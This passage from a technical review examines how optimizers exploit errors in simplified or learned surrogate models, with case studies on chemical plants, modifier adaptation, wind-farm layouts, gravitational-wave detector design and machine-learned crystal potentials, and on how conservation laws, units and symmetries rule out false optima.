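In the simulated plant, A and B form an intermediate C, which reacts with more B to give two saleable products, P and E. C also combines with P to form a waste, G. The simplified model omits C, so A and B react directly to form P and E, and A, B and P react to form G. Marchetti refitted one rate parameter for each of the model's two reactions to the measured outflow composition, and the optimizer then chose the temperature and the flow of B.

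The plant's best temperature is 89.7 °C, but repeated refitting settled at 84.0 °C from all three of Marchetti's starting points, including the plant's optimum. The flow of B ended up almost right, at 4.81 kilograms per second against an optimum of 4.79. The fit at 84.0 °C was close, with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points across the five measured substances. Solving the plant's equations at that point gives a profit of about $181 per second, compared with $191 at the true optimum. This 5% loss is modest, but an engineer would have had no reason to suspect it from the fit.

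Marchetti then looked for parameter values that would give the model the same optimum as the plant, and found two pairs. At that optimum, the plant's outflow contains 39.0% unreacted B, while the model predicts 41.7% with the better pair and 19.4% with the other. A least-squares fit selects neither pair, so refitting could not lead to the right settings, even though the model could have produced them with different parameter values.

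### A learned rate inside correct balances

A grey-box model can replace the wrong equation with a flexible learned part, but this may not remove the problem. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) tested such a model on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. One reaction produces vinyl acetate and another burns the raw material to carbon dioxide. The model kept the exact mass balances and gas law, and two small neural networks learned the reaction rates.

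Dake and colleagues trained and tested the models under conditions a real plant could hardly offer. The training data covered exactly the region the optimizer would search, including the area around the true optimum, so the models never had to extrapolate. In most tests the measurements were also noise-free. They trained each type of model 20 times from different random starting weights. The hybrid models predicted held-out concentrations with errors of about 2%, and all 20 gave almost the same predictions, which an engineer would normally take as a good sign.

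The optimizer nevertheless found many different optima in these models, while the plant has only one. In the worst case, settings from a hybrid model trained on slightly noisy data lost just over 30% of the plant's profit. Settings from the worst black-box model lost more than 50%. The balances therefore helped, but they did not make the chosen settings reliable.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. A model with the correct form of rate law recovered the plant's optimum from about 0.25% of the data, and lost only 1.3% of the profit when the measurements had 1% noise. Networks trained directly on reaction rates also recovered it, so the networks were flexible enough and the data were sufficient. The problem was training on concentrations, usually the only measurements a real plant would provide, because very different rate functions can produce nearly the same concentrations. When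 Dake and colleagues took the networks trained successfully on rates and continued training them on concentrations, the weights moved away from their starting values and usually ended at a worse optimum.

The losses are large partly because the process has a thin profit margin. At the best settings, profit is 7.4% of revenue, so losing 30% of the profit means losing about 2% of revenue, which is about the size of the models' prediction errors. A process with a wider margin would probably lose a smaller share of its profit, though Dake and colleagues describe this margin as typical of commodity chemicals. They recommend that engineers check that a data-driven model can find the known optimum of a benchmark like theirs before testing it on a plant.

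### Modifier adaptation

Refitting corrects the model's value at the current setting. An optimizer needs the slope, and modifier adaptation corrects that instead. The engineer keeps the wrong model with its parameters fixed, measures how the plant's yield changes around the current setting u_k, and adds the difference between the plant's slope and the model's:

f̂_k(u) = f̂(u) + λ_k·(u − u_k), with λ_k = f′(u_k) − f̂′(u_k).

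In the yield example, fix θ at 4. The model's slope is 4 − u and the plant's is 4 − 2u, so λ_k = −u_k. The corrected model has the slope 4 − u − u_k, which is zero at

u(next) = 4 − u.

An engineer who starts at u = 1 and follows this rule alternates between 1 and 3 forever. An engineer who goes only half of the way each time reaches u + ½·(4 − u − u) = 2, the true optimum, in one step from any starting point. The slopes of the plant and the corrected model are both zero at u = 2, so the search stays there. The model still predicts a yield of 6 at this point, where the reactor gives 4, but this error is harmless because it does not change where the peak is.

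The half step is exactly right in the example only because the plant's curve bends twice as sharply as the model's. On a real plant, nobody knows this ratio. François, Costello and colleagues (2016), in *Extension of Modifier Adaptation for Controlled Plants using Static Open-Loop Models*, explain that larger steps converge faster but may oscillate or fail to converge, while small steps are safer and slower, so engineers have to tune the step by simulation or trial. The theory does not guarantee convergence. It guarantees only that if the procedure converges and the slope measurements are perfect, the point it reaches meets the plant's own first-order conditions.

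The model also needs the right curvature. If the engineer's model were 4u + 0.5u², it would bend upwards and have no peak. Modifier adaptation adds only a straight line, which cannot change the curvature, so the optimizer would go to the edge of the permitted range. When minimizing a cost, the optimizer needs a model that bends upwards at the plant's optimum, and François and colleagues note that a convex approximation of the model is enough to ensure this. Learned models can also have the wrong curvature. One of the hybrid models of Dake and colleagues had an optimum near a saddle, where the surface curves up in one direction and down in another, and they expect modifier adaptation to fail to converge there.

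The main difficulty is measuring the slopes. A plant with five settings needs at least six steady operating points for each estimate, and after every change the engineers must wait for the plant to settle. Marchetti warns that the estimate may be meaningless if conditions change in the meantime. Measurement noise adds further error. Suppose yield measurements in the example have a standard error of 0.05 and the engineer estimates the slope from two runs 0.1 apart. The error in the slope is then 0.05·√2/0.1, or about 0.7, and a half step would typically miss the optimum by about 0.35. Runs further apart would reduce this error, but they measure an average slope over a wider interval.

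Measuring slopes only in the few directions that matter most requires fewer measurements. *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* (Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment to find the flight path that gave the greatest pull on the line of a 2.5-square-metre kite, of a kind that could generate wind power. The model had four short equations and was too crude to optimize the pull by itself. An analysis of the model suggested that only two features of the path mattered much, its height and curvature, so the researchers measured slopes for those two and averaged each measurement over seven loops to reduce the effect of gusts. The average pull rose from about 80 kilograms to about 135. When the kite flew the original path again at the end, the pull was back to about 80 kilograms, so a stronger wind probably does not explain the gain.

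Some plants can be optimized without the slopes. If enough limits meet at the optimum to fix every setting, the engineer only has to know where those limits are. Marchetti and colleagues ran a commercial fuel cell this way. They measured the model's errors in quantities such as cell voltage and temperature, and shifted its limits by those amounts. At an output of one kilowatt, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64%. The argument against simplified physics is weaker for such plants, because an omitted loss does not mislead the optimizer as long as the model still identifies the right limits.

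### Learning the mismatch

Some recent methods learn the difference between the plant and the model from past measurements, so the engineer does not have to measure slopes again at every step. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) fits a Gaussian process to the mismatch in the cost and in each limit, and adds it to the physical model. This is the parallel grey-box structure. In the yield example with θ = 4, the mismatch is −0.5u², so runs at loads of 1, 2 and 3 would give differences of −0.5, −2 and −4.5. A smooth curve through those points supplies the missing slope and the missing curvature, which the straight-line correction cannot supply.

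Far from any measurement, this Gaussian process returns to a constant, which del Rio Chanona and colleagues consider the safe choice. But adding a constant does not change the physical model's slope, so outside the data the corrected model again ignores the omitted loss and overestimates the gain. If the engineer in the example had tried only loads between 1 and 1.5, the corrected model would soon point towards u = 4 again. The method therefore confines each step to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current setting whose size depends on how well the Gaussian process has been predicting the mismatch. Within that region, it chooses settings as Bayesian optimization does.

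*Convergence Certificate for Stochastic Derivative-Free Trust-Region Methods based on Gaussian Processes* (2020) tests a similar scheme on a simulated batch reactor with four reactions, of which the model contains only two. The two missing reactions use up a raw material and the product, so the model omits the kind of losses that an optimizer exploits. The Gaussian process started from 20 trials around the model's optimum. When the researchers changed the reactor's behaviour, the physical model's recommended settings performed much worse. The corrected scheme adapted quickly without being given any information about the change, and did significantly better than the physical model alone.

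Slope measurements can also help engineers choose between physical models. In the yield example, the refitted model matches the reactor's yield at u = 2.67 exactly, but its slope there is zero while the reactor's is −1.33. Matias and Jäschke score several candidate models on both values and slopes while the plant is running, and switch to the best one when the current model no longer fits. They then apply modifier adaptation to the chosen model, so the plant can reach its optimum even if every candidate is wrong.

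An optimizer can also search without the physical equations. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, did this for a process that separates methane from carbon dioxide by trapping the carbon dioxide in a solid under pressure. Their surrogate was a neural network, and a detailed simulation stood in for the plant. When the share of carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, a change that the network had no input for, the purity of the methane fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. They retrained the network on 43 new runs close to the current settings, each of which operated the simulated plant until its cycle settled. The next optimization brought the purity back to 90.3%.

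In another test, the solid gradually lost its capacity to trap carbon dioxide, and the choice of training data mattered more. When Rebello and colleagues retrained the network on samples from the whole remaining range of capacities, the optimizer chose settings that broke the plant's limits. When they used samples from the capacity at which the plant would next operate, purity stayed above 92.4% once the plant had settled.

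## The case for relying on data and verification

Rebello and colleagues optimized a separation process using a neural network with no physical equations, and the optimizer still found good settings when they retrained the network on the right runs. Some engineers would make this their general approach, fitting a flexible surrogate to good simulations, checking the designs an optimizer proposes, adding the results to the training data and searching again. They argue mainly that more data cannot correct a wrong equation, whereas a flexible surrogate has no built-in error for the optimizer to exploit.

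The reactor's true yield is 4u − u², but the engineer's model, θu − 0.5u², fixes the loss at half its true size, so repeated refitting settles at u = 2.67. If the engineer instead fits a + b·u + c·u², so that the data also determine the size of the loss, runs at any three different loads recover the true curve and its peak at u = 2. Real surrogates rarely have exactly the right form, but more runs bring a flexible one closer to the true curve.

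Checking designs against the high-fidelity model also eliminates false optima. Suppose the surrogate matches the high-fidelity model at every checked design, and neither model's values change by more than L per unit of distance between designs. The surrogate can then overestimate by at most 2Ld at a distance d from the nearest checked design. Each check removes the overestimate at one design and limits it nearby, so in a bounded design space, repeated checks eventually eliminate the false optima. This can take many checks. If d is small enough only when the checked designs cover every combination of ten levels per setting, six settings may need a million checks.

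Underestimates are harder to find. Suppose the engineer has tried loads of 0, 1 and 4, with yields of 0, 3 and 0, and the surrogate joins these points with straight lines. The surrogate peaks at a load of 1, with a yield of 3. The engineer checks this design, finds that the prediction is correct and stops, although a load of 2 would yield 4. The usual remedy is to spend some runs on designs where the surrogate is uncertain, as Bayesian optimization does, but many of those designs are poor.

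### Caution without new data

Sometimes nobody can run new simulations or experiments during the search. Conservative training, the 2021 method of Trabucco and colleagues, was an early remedy for black-box surrogates in this situation. During training, the method starts from known designs and takes 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate, which leads to the kind of design an optimizer would choose. It then adds to the training objective the term

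α·(average prediction at those designs − average prediction at the known designs),

where α sets the weight. Minimizing this term lowers the predictions where an optimizer would go and raises them at the known designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the predictions. On seven design problems, which included protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials, the method did best on four.

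Conservative training lowers predictions for untested designs without any information about which ones are good. In the reactor with data from 300 to 350 kelvin and a side reaction at 370, it would lower the predictions at 360 as well as at 380, even if 360 were the best temperature. If α is too large, the optimizer cannot propose any design outside the data.

Since then, researchers able to run more simulations have tried to make surrogates accurate outside the original data instead of pessimistic there. Some simulate the designs an optimizer proposes and retrain on the results. Others train on up to about a hundred million simulations.

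### Retraining on proposed designs

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, used retraining on a very large scale. These detectors send laser light along paths of up to several kilometres and measure tiny changes in the lengths of those paths. A designer chooses the positions and properties of the mirrors, beam splitters and lasers. The high-fidelity model is the optics simulator Finesse.

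The surrogate is a neural network that predicts the light power on each component and the detector's sensitivity, meaning the smallest stretching of space it can register, at each of 101 frequencies. Changing a single parameter can change the sensitivity by up to ten orders of magnitude. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues decided against a physics-informed network because they had no simple physical laws to constrain these outputs.

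The network first trained on a million random designs, of which fewer than 5% were usable, mostly because the others put too much light on some component. Next came 200,000 searches on this surrogate, with five designs kept from each. Finesse simulated these million new designs, and the network trained on the old and new data together. The procedure was repeated for five rounds.

The table compares this procedure with an optimizer that called Finesse directly. It shows the time and the number of simulations each needed to reach an average sensitivity of 10⁻²⁰, where lower is better.

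| Parameters in the design | Finesse alone | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min, 5.5 million simulations | 54 min, 2.2 million |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min, 9.6 million | 1 h 50 min, 2.2 million |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min, 25.6 million | 3 h 24 min, 2.2 million |

Much of the advantage comes from gradients. Finesse does not supply them, so a direct optimizer has to estimate them from many simulations, which takes more computation with every added parameter. A neural network supplies its gradients with little extra computation, and it runs on graphics processors, which can carry out thousands of searches at once.

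The figure of 2.2 million matches the random designs plus one round of proposals, including the extra 10% of samples for testing. If that is what it counts, a surrogate trained only on random designs was enough to reach the target, and the later rounds improved on it. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report that the first surrogate led to valid designs much more sensitive than any in its training data. This is successful extrapolation without built-in physics, but the conditions were generous, because with a million proposals to check, most can be false optima as long as some are good.

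### Neural surrogates and simple formulas for wind farms

Wind farms allow a more direct comparison of learned and simple physical surrogates. A turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, and another turbine in that wake produces less power. Engineers search for the layout that produces the most energy in a year, given the site's wind speeds and directions.

*Validation of RANS-calibrated engineering models and ANN-based surrogate for wind farm flow* (Schøler, Simutis and colleagues, 2026) compared three surrogates for this search. The high-fidelity model was a Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) simulation, which computes the average airflow and uses an approximate model for turbulence. Two of the surrogates are short formulas with five adjustable parameters each. One, based on TurbOPark, gives the wake a bell-shaped profile at every distance from the turbine. The other, a super-Gaussian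 formula, also represents the flatter profile close behind the turbine. The third surrogate is a neural network with about 29,000 weights for the wind speed alone, trained on RANS simulations of a single turbine's wake.

To make the comparison fair, Schøler and colleagues recalibrated both formulas to RANS simulations of a single wake. This cut TurbOPark's average error in wind speed from 0.67% to 0.16% and the super-Gaussian formula's from 0.35% to 0.20%. To model a whole farm, all three surrogates use the same software, which applies a simplified physical rule and adds up the slowdowns caused by individual turbines. The neural surrogate is therefore flexible only about the shape of a single wake. In 2024, the group had tried training a network on both data and physical equations, but the gains were too small to justify it.

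The first test covered airflow predictions for 18 wind farm layouts with 6 to 50 turbines. The neural surrogate had the lowest error throughout. All the surrogates became less accurate when the turbines stood closer together, where adding up separate wakes is a poorer approximation.

For each surrogate, Schøler and colleagues ran three gradient-based optimizers from the same five random layouts, then used RANS to check the layout with the highest predicted energy. Each check covers 1,584 combinations of wind speed and direction, though shortcuts reduce the number the solver has to run. A check takes 28 to 33 hours on 1,000 processor cores. The table gives the results in gigawatt-hours per year.

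| Surrogate | Predicted | Checked with RANS | Gap | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurbOPark, recalibrated | 2,974 | 3,093 | −119 | 0.7 h |
| TurbOPark, original parameters | 2,750 | 3,091 | −341 | 0.5 h |
| Super-Gaussian, original parameters | 2,972 | 3,090 | −118 | 0.4 h |
| Super-Gaussian, recalibrated | 3,050 | 3,083 | −33 | 4.5 h |
| Neural surrogate | 3,042 | 3,080 | −38 | 159 h |

The two surrogates that predicted the annual energy best produced the two worst layouts. Recalibration made the super-Gaussian formula much more accurate but its layout slightly worse. TurbOPark with its original parameters underestimated the energy by 11%, but its layout was within 0.1% of the best. As in the chemical plants, an error in the predicted value does little harm if it barely moves the optimum.

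Every gap in the table is negative, so every layout did better when checked than its surrogate had predicted. Exploitation usually produces the opposite pattern, although a general underestimate could hide some of it. The neural surrogate did worse instead because the optimizer stopped at a local optimum. Schøler and colleagues scored all the checked layouts with every surrogate, and some layouts found with other surrogates scored higher on the neural surrogate than its own layout did. The same happened with the recalibrated super-Gaussian formula, but not with TurbOPark.

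Schøler and colleagues suspect that a more detailed wake creates more local optima, because moving a turbine slightly into or out of a sharply defined wake changes the predicted energy. To test this, they added one turbine to the best TurbOPark layout and mapped the change in energy with that turbine at each point on a grid. TurbOPark's map was only slightly smoother than the others, and they consider the evidence inconclusive.

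Search time may matter as much. One search with the neural surrogate took about as long as 230 searches with TurbOPark, each of which could have started from a different layout. The software could not compute gradients on graphics processors, so faster hardware might narrow this difference.

The differences in verified energy are also small. The best and worst layouts in the table differ by 0.4%, and the table has only one layout per surrogate, for one site. When Schøler and colleagues added blockage, the slowing of the wind in front of the turbines, they used ten random starts and a single optimizer. All five layouts then produced between 3,088 and 3,092 gigawatt-hours, and the neural surrogate's, at 3,089, was no longer the worst. The neural surrogate's last place in the table may therefore be largely due to chance in the search. Still, better accuracy on the airflow did not produce better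 layouts in this study, which weakens the argument that enough good simulations are all a surrogate needs.

### Learning a correction from fourteen simulations

A network can also learn to correct a simple wake formula, which reduces the number of simulations it needs for training. Gholami Anjiraki, Santoni and colleagues (2025), in *Wind farm layout optimization using a novel machine learning approach*, did this for South Fork, a farm of 12 turbines off the coast of Rhode Island. The formula computes a map of wind speed throughout the farm, and the network corrects it. The training targets came from large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger turbulent eddies directly and needs more computing time than RANS. They used 14 simulations for training, each of which took about 34,500 processor-hours.

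The correction cut the average relative error in wind speed from 8.3% to 1.8% on a layout absent from the training data. But Gholami Anjiraki and colleagues also used this layout during training to decide when to save the network and when to slow its learning, so the 1.8% is probably somewhat optimistic.

An optimizer then moved the turbines one at a time between the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and kept every move that raised the predicted energy. The final layout's predicted energy was about 2% higher than the existing layout's. Compared with large-eddy simulations of the new layout under three wind conditions, the corrected formula had errors of 2.2% to 2.4%, while the formula alone had errors of about 8.5%. The correction therefore remained accurate on a layout chosen by an optimizer, though slightly less so than on the test layout.

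These checks do not confirm the gain in energy. Gholami Anjiraki and colleagues computed the annual energy of both layouts with the surrogate and used the simulations only to check the airflow around the new one. Turbine power rises with the cube of wind speed, so a 2% error in the speed at a turbine becomes a 6% error in its power, three times the predicted gain. Much of this error may be the same for both layouts and cancel out, but only simulating both could show that. Gholami Anjiraki and colleagues also did not optimize a layout with the uncorrected formula. In the comparison by Schøler and colleagues, formulas with larger errors produced layouts at least as good, so the correction may not have been needed to find this one.

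### Checks that an optimizer can exploit

Verification can miss exploitation if it uses the same simplifications as the search. Fischetti and Fischetti (2026), in *GPU-accelerated wind farm layout search with a distilled endogenous wake model (EndoWake)*, found a clear case at Lillgrund, a Swedish offshore farm with 48 turbines. Their surrogate, EndoWake, calculates the wind speed on a grid from four parameters that they fitted to one simulated wake. A search can score a layout only at a limited number of wind directions. Wakes are narrow, so two turbines can avoid each other's wakes at every scored direction and still interfere at directions in between.

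The search with EndoWake scored each layout at five wind directions in every 30-degree sector. Fischetti and Fischetti then checked the layouts with RANS. At the sector centres, which the search had also used, the layouts produced on average 4.1% more power than the starting layouts. Halfway between the centres, they produced 1.5% less. A second search used an established wake formula in the PyWake software and 30 evenly spaced wind directions. Its layouts gained about 1% in both checks.

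At randomly drawn directions, the average gains were 0.6% with EndoWake and 1.4% with PyWake, but five starting layouts were too few to establish a difference. Checking only the sector centres would have shown EndoWake ahead by about three percentage points, a lead that the other two checks did not support. Schøler and colleagues scored layouts at every degree during the search to address this problem, though RANS required too much computation to run at more than every fifth degree.

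Fischetti and Fischetti then moved the checks inside the search. EndoWake ranks a large sample of possible moves of one or two turbines, and PyWake, which serves as the high-fidelity model here, evaluates the highest-ranked moves. The search accepts a move only if PyWake predicts an improvement. On 20 new starting layouts, this raised power by 4.28% on average in 38 seconds, using about 20,000 PyWake evaluations. A search with PyWake alone reached 4.33% but took 294 seconds and 391,000 evaluations.

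They also deliberately made EndoWake worse by giving it fewer wind directions, while PyWake kept all 360. The table shows the average power gain over five starting layouts, calculated with PyWake. A search with PyWake alone gained 4.26% from the same layouts.

| Directions used by EndoWake | EndoWake alone | EndoWake with PyWake checks |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 4.05% | 4.29% |
| 120 | 3.70% | 4.21% |
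| 36 | 2.91% | 3.98% |
| 12 | 0.41% | 1.38% |

With 36 directions, checking each move with PyWake recovered most of the loss, because it rejected moves that looked good only because they fell between the wakes. With 12 directions, checking recovered little. EndoWake ranked so many bad moves at the top that the search stopped early, even though PyWake alone could still find an average of 120 improving moves from the final layouts. Checks can remove false optima, but the surrogate still has to propose good designs.

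### Twelve learned potentials search for crystals

Materials scientists have much larger collections of high-fidelity data than wind engineers do. To predict which crystal a compound forms, they search for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, called the ground state. The usual high-fidelity model is density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons. A machine-learned potential is a surrogate that predicts the energy from the positions of the atoms. Because the search minimizes energy, a false optimum is an arrangement whose predicted energy is too low.

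In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested twelve general-purpose potentials that cover most of the periodic table, without training them further. For each of 12 inorganic compounds, an evolutionary search began with 100 random structures and ran for 100 generations. The search made new structures by altering an existing one, combining two or starting afresh. Each potential then relaxed the structures, moving the atoms until the forces were close to zero, which took about 10,000 relaxations per search. The researchers then relaxed the best candidates again with DFT.

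Marcial and colleagues test directly for exploitation. They require that "spuriously overstabilized unphysical structures" not dominate a potential's energy landscape, and that a short list of the best candidates include at least one that DFT relaxes to the true ground state.

Eleven of the twelve potentials did well for most compounds. The exception was M3GNet, the oldest. The main comparison covers eleven compounds, since one other had too many structures with nearly equal energies to rank. For ten of the eleven, four potentials always found the reference ground state and ranked it first. For nine of those ten, M3GNet's searches found structures that it wrongly placed below the ground state, by as much as 180 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom.

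All twelve potentials failed on the last compound, silver perchlorate. Every search found false structures containing oxygen molecules. The potentials placed these between 157 and 221 meV per atom below the true ground state, except for one whose error was about 10,000 meV per atom. Marcial and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that lacked solids containing molecular oxygen. They expect that retraining with such structures would fix it, but they did not test this. The built-in repulsion that some potentials apply to atoms that come too close would probably not help, because the atoms in an oxygen molecule are an ordinary distance apart.

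More training data appears to have helped MatterSim, a later potential than M3GNet, identify ground states. It uses the same type of network but was trained on 17 million structures, many of them far from equilibrium, compared with 0.2 million for M3GNet. Both have an average error of about 22 meV per atom when ranking low-energy structures, yet MatterSim ranked the reference ground state first for all ten compounds and M3GNet for only one. Average accuracy is again a poor guide to what an optimizer will find. The extra data may not fully explain the improvement, because MatterSim also has four times as many parameters.

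### Built-in symmetry and energy conservation in the same test

The potentials differ in which physical laws they enforce by design. Rotating a crystal does not change its energy, and some networks guarantee this while others must learn it from data. Energy conservation requires the forces on the atoms to be the negative gradient of a single energy function. A network that predicts forces directly can violate this requirement.

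The table compares five of the potentials. Ranking error is the typical error in the relative energies of low-energy structures. Copies is the number of shortlisted candidates that turned out to be the same ground state.

| Potential | Rotational symmetry fixed | Energy conservation fixed | Training structures | Parameters | Ranking error (meV per atom) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | Yes | Yes | 113 million | 30 million | 3.4 | 1.1 |
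| EquiformerV2 | Yes | No | 102 million | 98 million | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| SevenNet | Yes | Yes | 113 million | 26 million | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| PET-OAM | No | Yes | 113 million | 730 million | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| PET-MAD | No | Yes | 0.1 million | 3.5 million | 15.9 | 1.4 |

Built-in rotational symmetry does not determine how good a potential is. PET-OAM has to learn the symmetry, and with the same number of training structures it ranks structures almost as well as EquiformerV3 and much better than SevenNet, which both have it built in. But PET-OAM has 24 times as many parameters as EquiformerV3, so built-in symmetry may reduce the network size needed for a given accuracy. This comparison cannot establish that, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

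More surprisingly, PET-MAD ranked the ground state at or near the top as reliably as the best potentials, although it is a small model trained on only 100,000 structures and has no built-in rotational symmetry. The choice of training structures may matter more than their number, as the name of its dataset, Massive Atomic Diversity, suggests.

The evidence for fixing energy conservation is clearer, but it comes from one potential. EquiformerV2 is the only one of the twelve that predicts forces directly. It had the second-lowest ranking error, yet its candidate lists for the eleven compounds contained over 2,000 structures in total, against 500 to 870 for each of the others. Many of these structures were slightly distorted versions of one another, so an engineer would waste DFT runs finding the same ground state about 13 times. For EquiformerV3, which conserves energy, the figure was 1.1. But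 EquiformerV3 was also designed to have a smoother energy landscape, and Marcial and colleagues saw sudden jumps in EquiformerV2's predicted energy that may come from the way it approximates rotations on a grid.

The false optimum in silver perchlorate appeared with the potentials that enforce both laws and with those that enforce only one. Marcial and colleagues tested eleven compounds and used random searches, so they caution that they cannot always tell a bad potential from an unlucky search. The uncertainty on most of their scores is also too large to rank the better potentials.

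The searches also exploited DFT itself, which has several versions that use different approximations. Nearly all the potentials were trained on data from the version called PBE. For a compound of sodium, carbon and nitrogen, the searches found a new structure that PBE places 1.9 meV per atom below the known one in energy, but every other version tested places it 16 to 56 meV per atom above. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the result is probably an artefact of PBE. A check against PBE alone would have confirmed the new structure as more stable. For a compound of magnesium, boron and carbon, the searches found a structure that has a lower energy than those proposed before in every version tested.

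### What the checks cost

Each of these repairs needs high-fidelity simulations, and the computing time for these varies widely. In the searches for gravitational-wave detectors, Finesse ran about 220 simulations per second, a rate at which 2.2 million runs would take about three hours. Yeh needed 2.9 hours to simulate one power module, so the same number of runs would take more than 700 years one after another. The 14 training simulations for South Fork used about 480,000 processor-hours, more than the ten RANS checks by Schøler and colleagues combined.

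Checking moves during the search has the same limit. The search by Fischetti and Fischetti could confirm 20,000 moves because PyWake evaluates more than a thousand layouts per second. Their RANS simulation takes 405 seconds on 55 processor cores for one layout and one wind direction. At twelve directions per layout, confirming the same moves with it would take about three years. They used it only to judge finished layouts.

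Large training collections take even more resources to build, but many projects can share them. Anyone working with inorganic crystals can benefit from the hundred million DFT calculations behind the best potentials. Marcial and colleagues used these potentials for over three million relaxations while adding only some ten thousand DFT runs of their own. Nearly all the general-purpose potentials also did better than networks the group had previously fitted to single alloy systems. Wake data for one turbine model can likewise be reused for any farm that uses it. Engineers working on a new reactor with its own catalyst have no such collection and must do every run themselves.

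A surrogate is most useful where simulations take the most computation, which is also where it is hardest to run enough new ones to retrain it. In the wing benchmark of Yang and colleagues, a search can run only 32 simulations. Each false optimum it checks uses one of them, and if the simulation of a proposed wing fails, it returns no lift or drag value to train on. A physical law that ruled out some of these wings in advance would leave more simulations for the others.

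## Which false optima conservation laws, symmetries and units rule out

A law built into a surrogate removes only the false optima whose predicted values violate it. An engineer can often identify these before fitting a model by working out which values the law allows.

### Mass balances and equilibrium

The mass balance in the reactor example caps the yield at 100% but doesn't constrain the reaction rate. Balances rule out less as the number of substances grows. A burner fed with methane and oxygen can release methane, oxygen, carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, hydrogen and water. Balances on carbon, hydrogen and oxygen give three equations for these six amounts, which leaves three amounts free. An exhaust with no carbon monoxide can satisfy all three equations, so an optimizer that minimizes carbon monoxide can settle on a burner for which the surrogate wrongly predicts none.

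Thermodynamics sets a tighter limit when a reaction can run backwards. In a closed reactor that starts with pure A, the reaction stops when the ratio of B to A reaches the equilibrium constant K, so the yield cannot exceed K/(1 + K). Suppose the reaction releases 40 kilojoules per mole and K is 4 at 350 kelvin, which caps the yield at 80%. By the van 't Hoff equation, which relates K to temperature, K falls to about 0.72 at 400 kelvin and the cap falls to 42%. A black-box surrogate fitted to runs between 300 and 350 kelvin, where yield rises with temperature because the reaction speeds up, might predict 90% at 400 kelvin. The mass balance allows that prediction, but the equilibrium limit rules it out. Neither limit accounts for a side reaction that turns B into waste.

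Physical caps also rule out few false optima when good designs lie well below them. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy limits a wind turbine in open air to 59% of the energy in the wind that would otherwise cross its rotor area, and good turbines reach 45% to 50%. The wind farm layouts that Schøler and colleagues checked differed by less than half a percent in energy. A surrogate can rank such layouts wrongly even when all its predictions are well below the limit.

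### Units and the drag on a sphere

Units work differently, because they do not cap a prediction. They show which designs are the same case in disguise.

The drag force F on a smooth sphere depends on its speed v, its diameter D, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the air. These are five quantities measured in three units (kilograms, metres and seconds), and the only independent pure numbers they form are two:

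- the Reynolds number, Re = ρvD/μ, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, and
- the drag coefficient, C = F/(½ρv²·πD²/4), which is the force divided by a reference force.

A true relation between the five quantities cannot depend on the choice of units, so it must be a relation between the two dimensionless numbers, C = g(Re). Fitting the curve g takes about ten runs, compared with 10,000 for a black-box surrogate that samples four inputs at ten levels each.

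Suppose the engineer has data for a sphere 0.1 metres across, at speeds from 1 to 10 metres per second. In ordinary air these runs cover Reynolds numbers from about 6,700 to 67,000. A surrogate that takes speed and diameter as separate inputs has been trained on only one diameter, so it must extrapolate far to predict the drag on a 0.5-metre sphere. But at 1 metre per second the larger sphere has a Reynolds number of about 33,000, which is in the middle of the data and the same as for the small sphere at 5 metres per second. The drag force is also the same, about 0.05 newtons, because the definitions of the Reynolds number and the drag coefficient C combine to F = (π/8)·(μ²/ρ)·Re²·C.

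At 10 metres per second the large sphere has a Reynolds number of about 330,000, five times the highest value in the data. Near 330,000 the layer of air next to the surface turns turbulent and stays attached further round the back of the sphere. This narrows the wake, and the drag coefficient drops from nearly 0.5 to about 0.2 or lower. A surrogate that keeps the drag coefficient of 0.45 from its training data predicts a force of 5.3 newtons, but the force is 2.4 newtons if the coefficient is 0.2.

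Whether an optimizer exploits this error depends on the goal. If the goal is a ball that brakes a falling load, the optimizer will favor the large, fast sphere, which is a false optimum. An optimizer seeking low drag will instead pass over a good design, and checking the designs it chose will not reveal the one it missed.

The method also relies on a complete list of quantities. Surface roughness adds a third dimensionless number, the height of the bumps divided by the diameter. Dimples make a golf ball's drag drop earlier, at Reynolds numbers below 100,000, but a surrogate that takes only Re as input predicts the same drag coefficient for a dimpled ball and a smooth one at the same Re. Near the speed of sound, the ratio of the flow speed to the speed of sound also matters.

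The engineer can still use dimensional analysis to work out which tests would supply the missing data. The 0.1-metre sphere reaches a Reynolds number of 330,000 at 50 metres per second in air or 3.3 metres per second in water, and either test is easier than building the large sphere.

### Symmetries copy knowledge and errors

Suppose two identical reactors run side by side and share a feed. Swapping their temperatures cannot change the total yield, so a run at 340 and 360 kelvin also gives the yield at 360 and 340. A surrogate with this symmetry built in gets two data points from each run, but it also repeats its errors. If it overpredicts the yield at the first pair of temperatures by five percentage points, it does the same at the swapped pair, and checking either pair corrects both.

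If a surrogate does not enforce a symmetry, its errors at two equivalent designs can differ, and the optimizer picks the one whose error makes it look better. Engineers can number the 48 turbines of the Lillgrund wind farm in about 10⁶¹ ways, all of which describe the same farm, so any difference between a surrogate's predictions for them is error that the optimizer can exploit. Enforcing the symmetry removes these differences, but it rules out a false optimum only if that optimum is a copy of a design somebody has checked.

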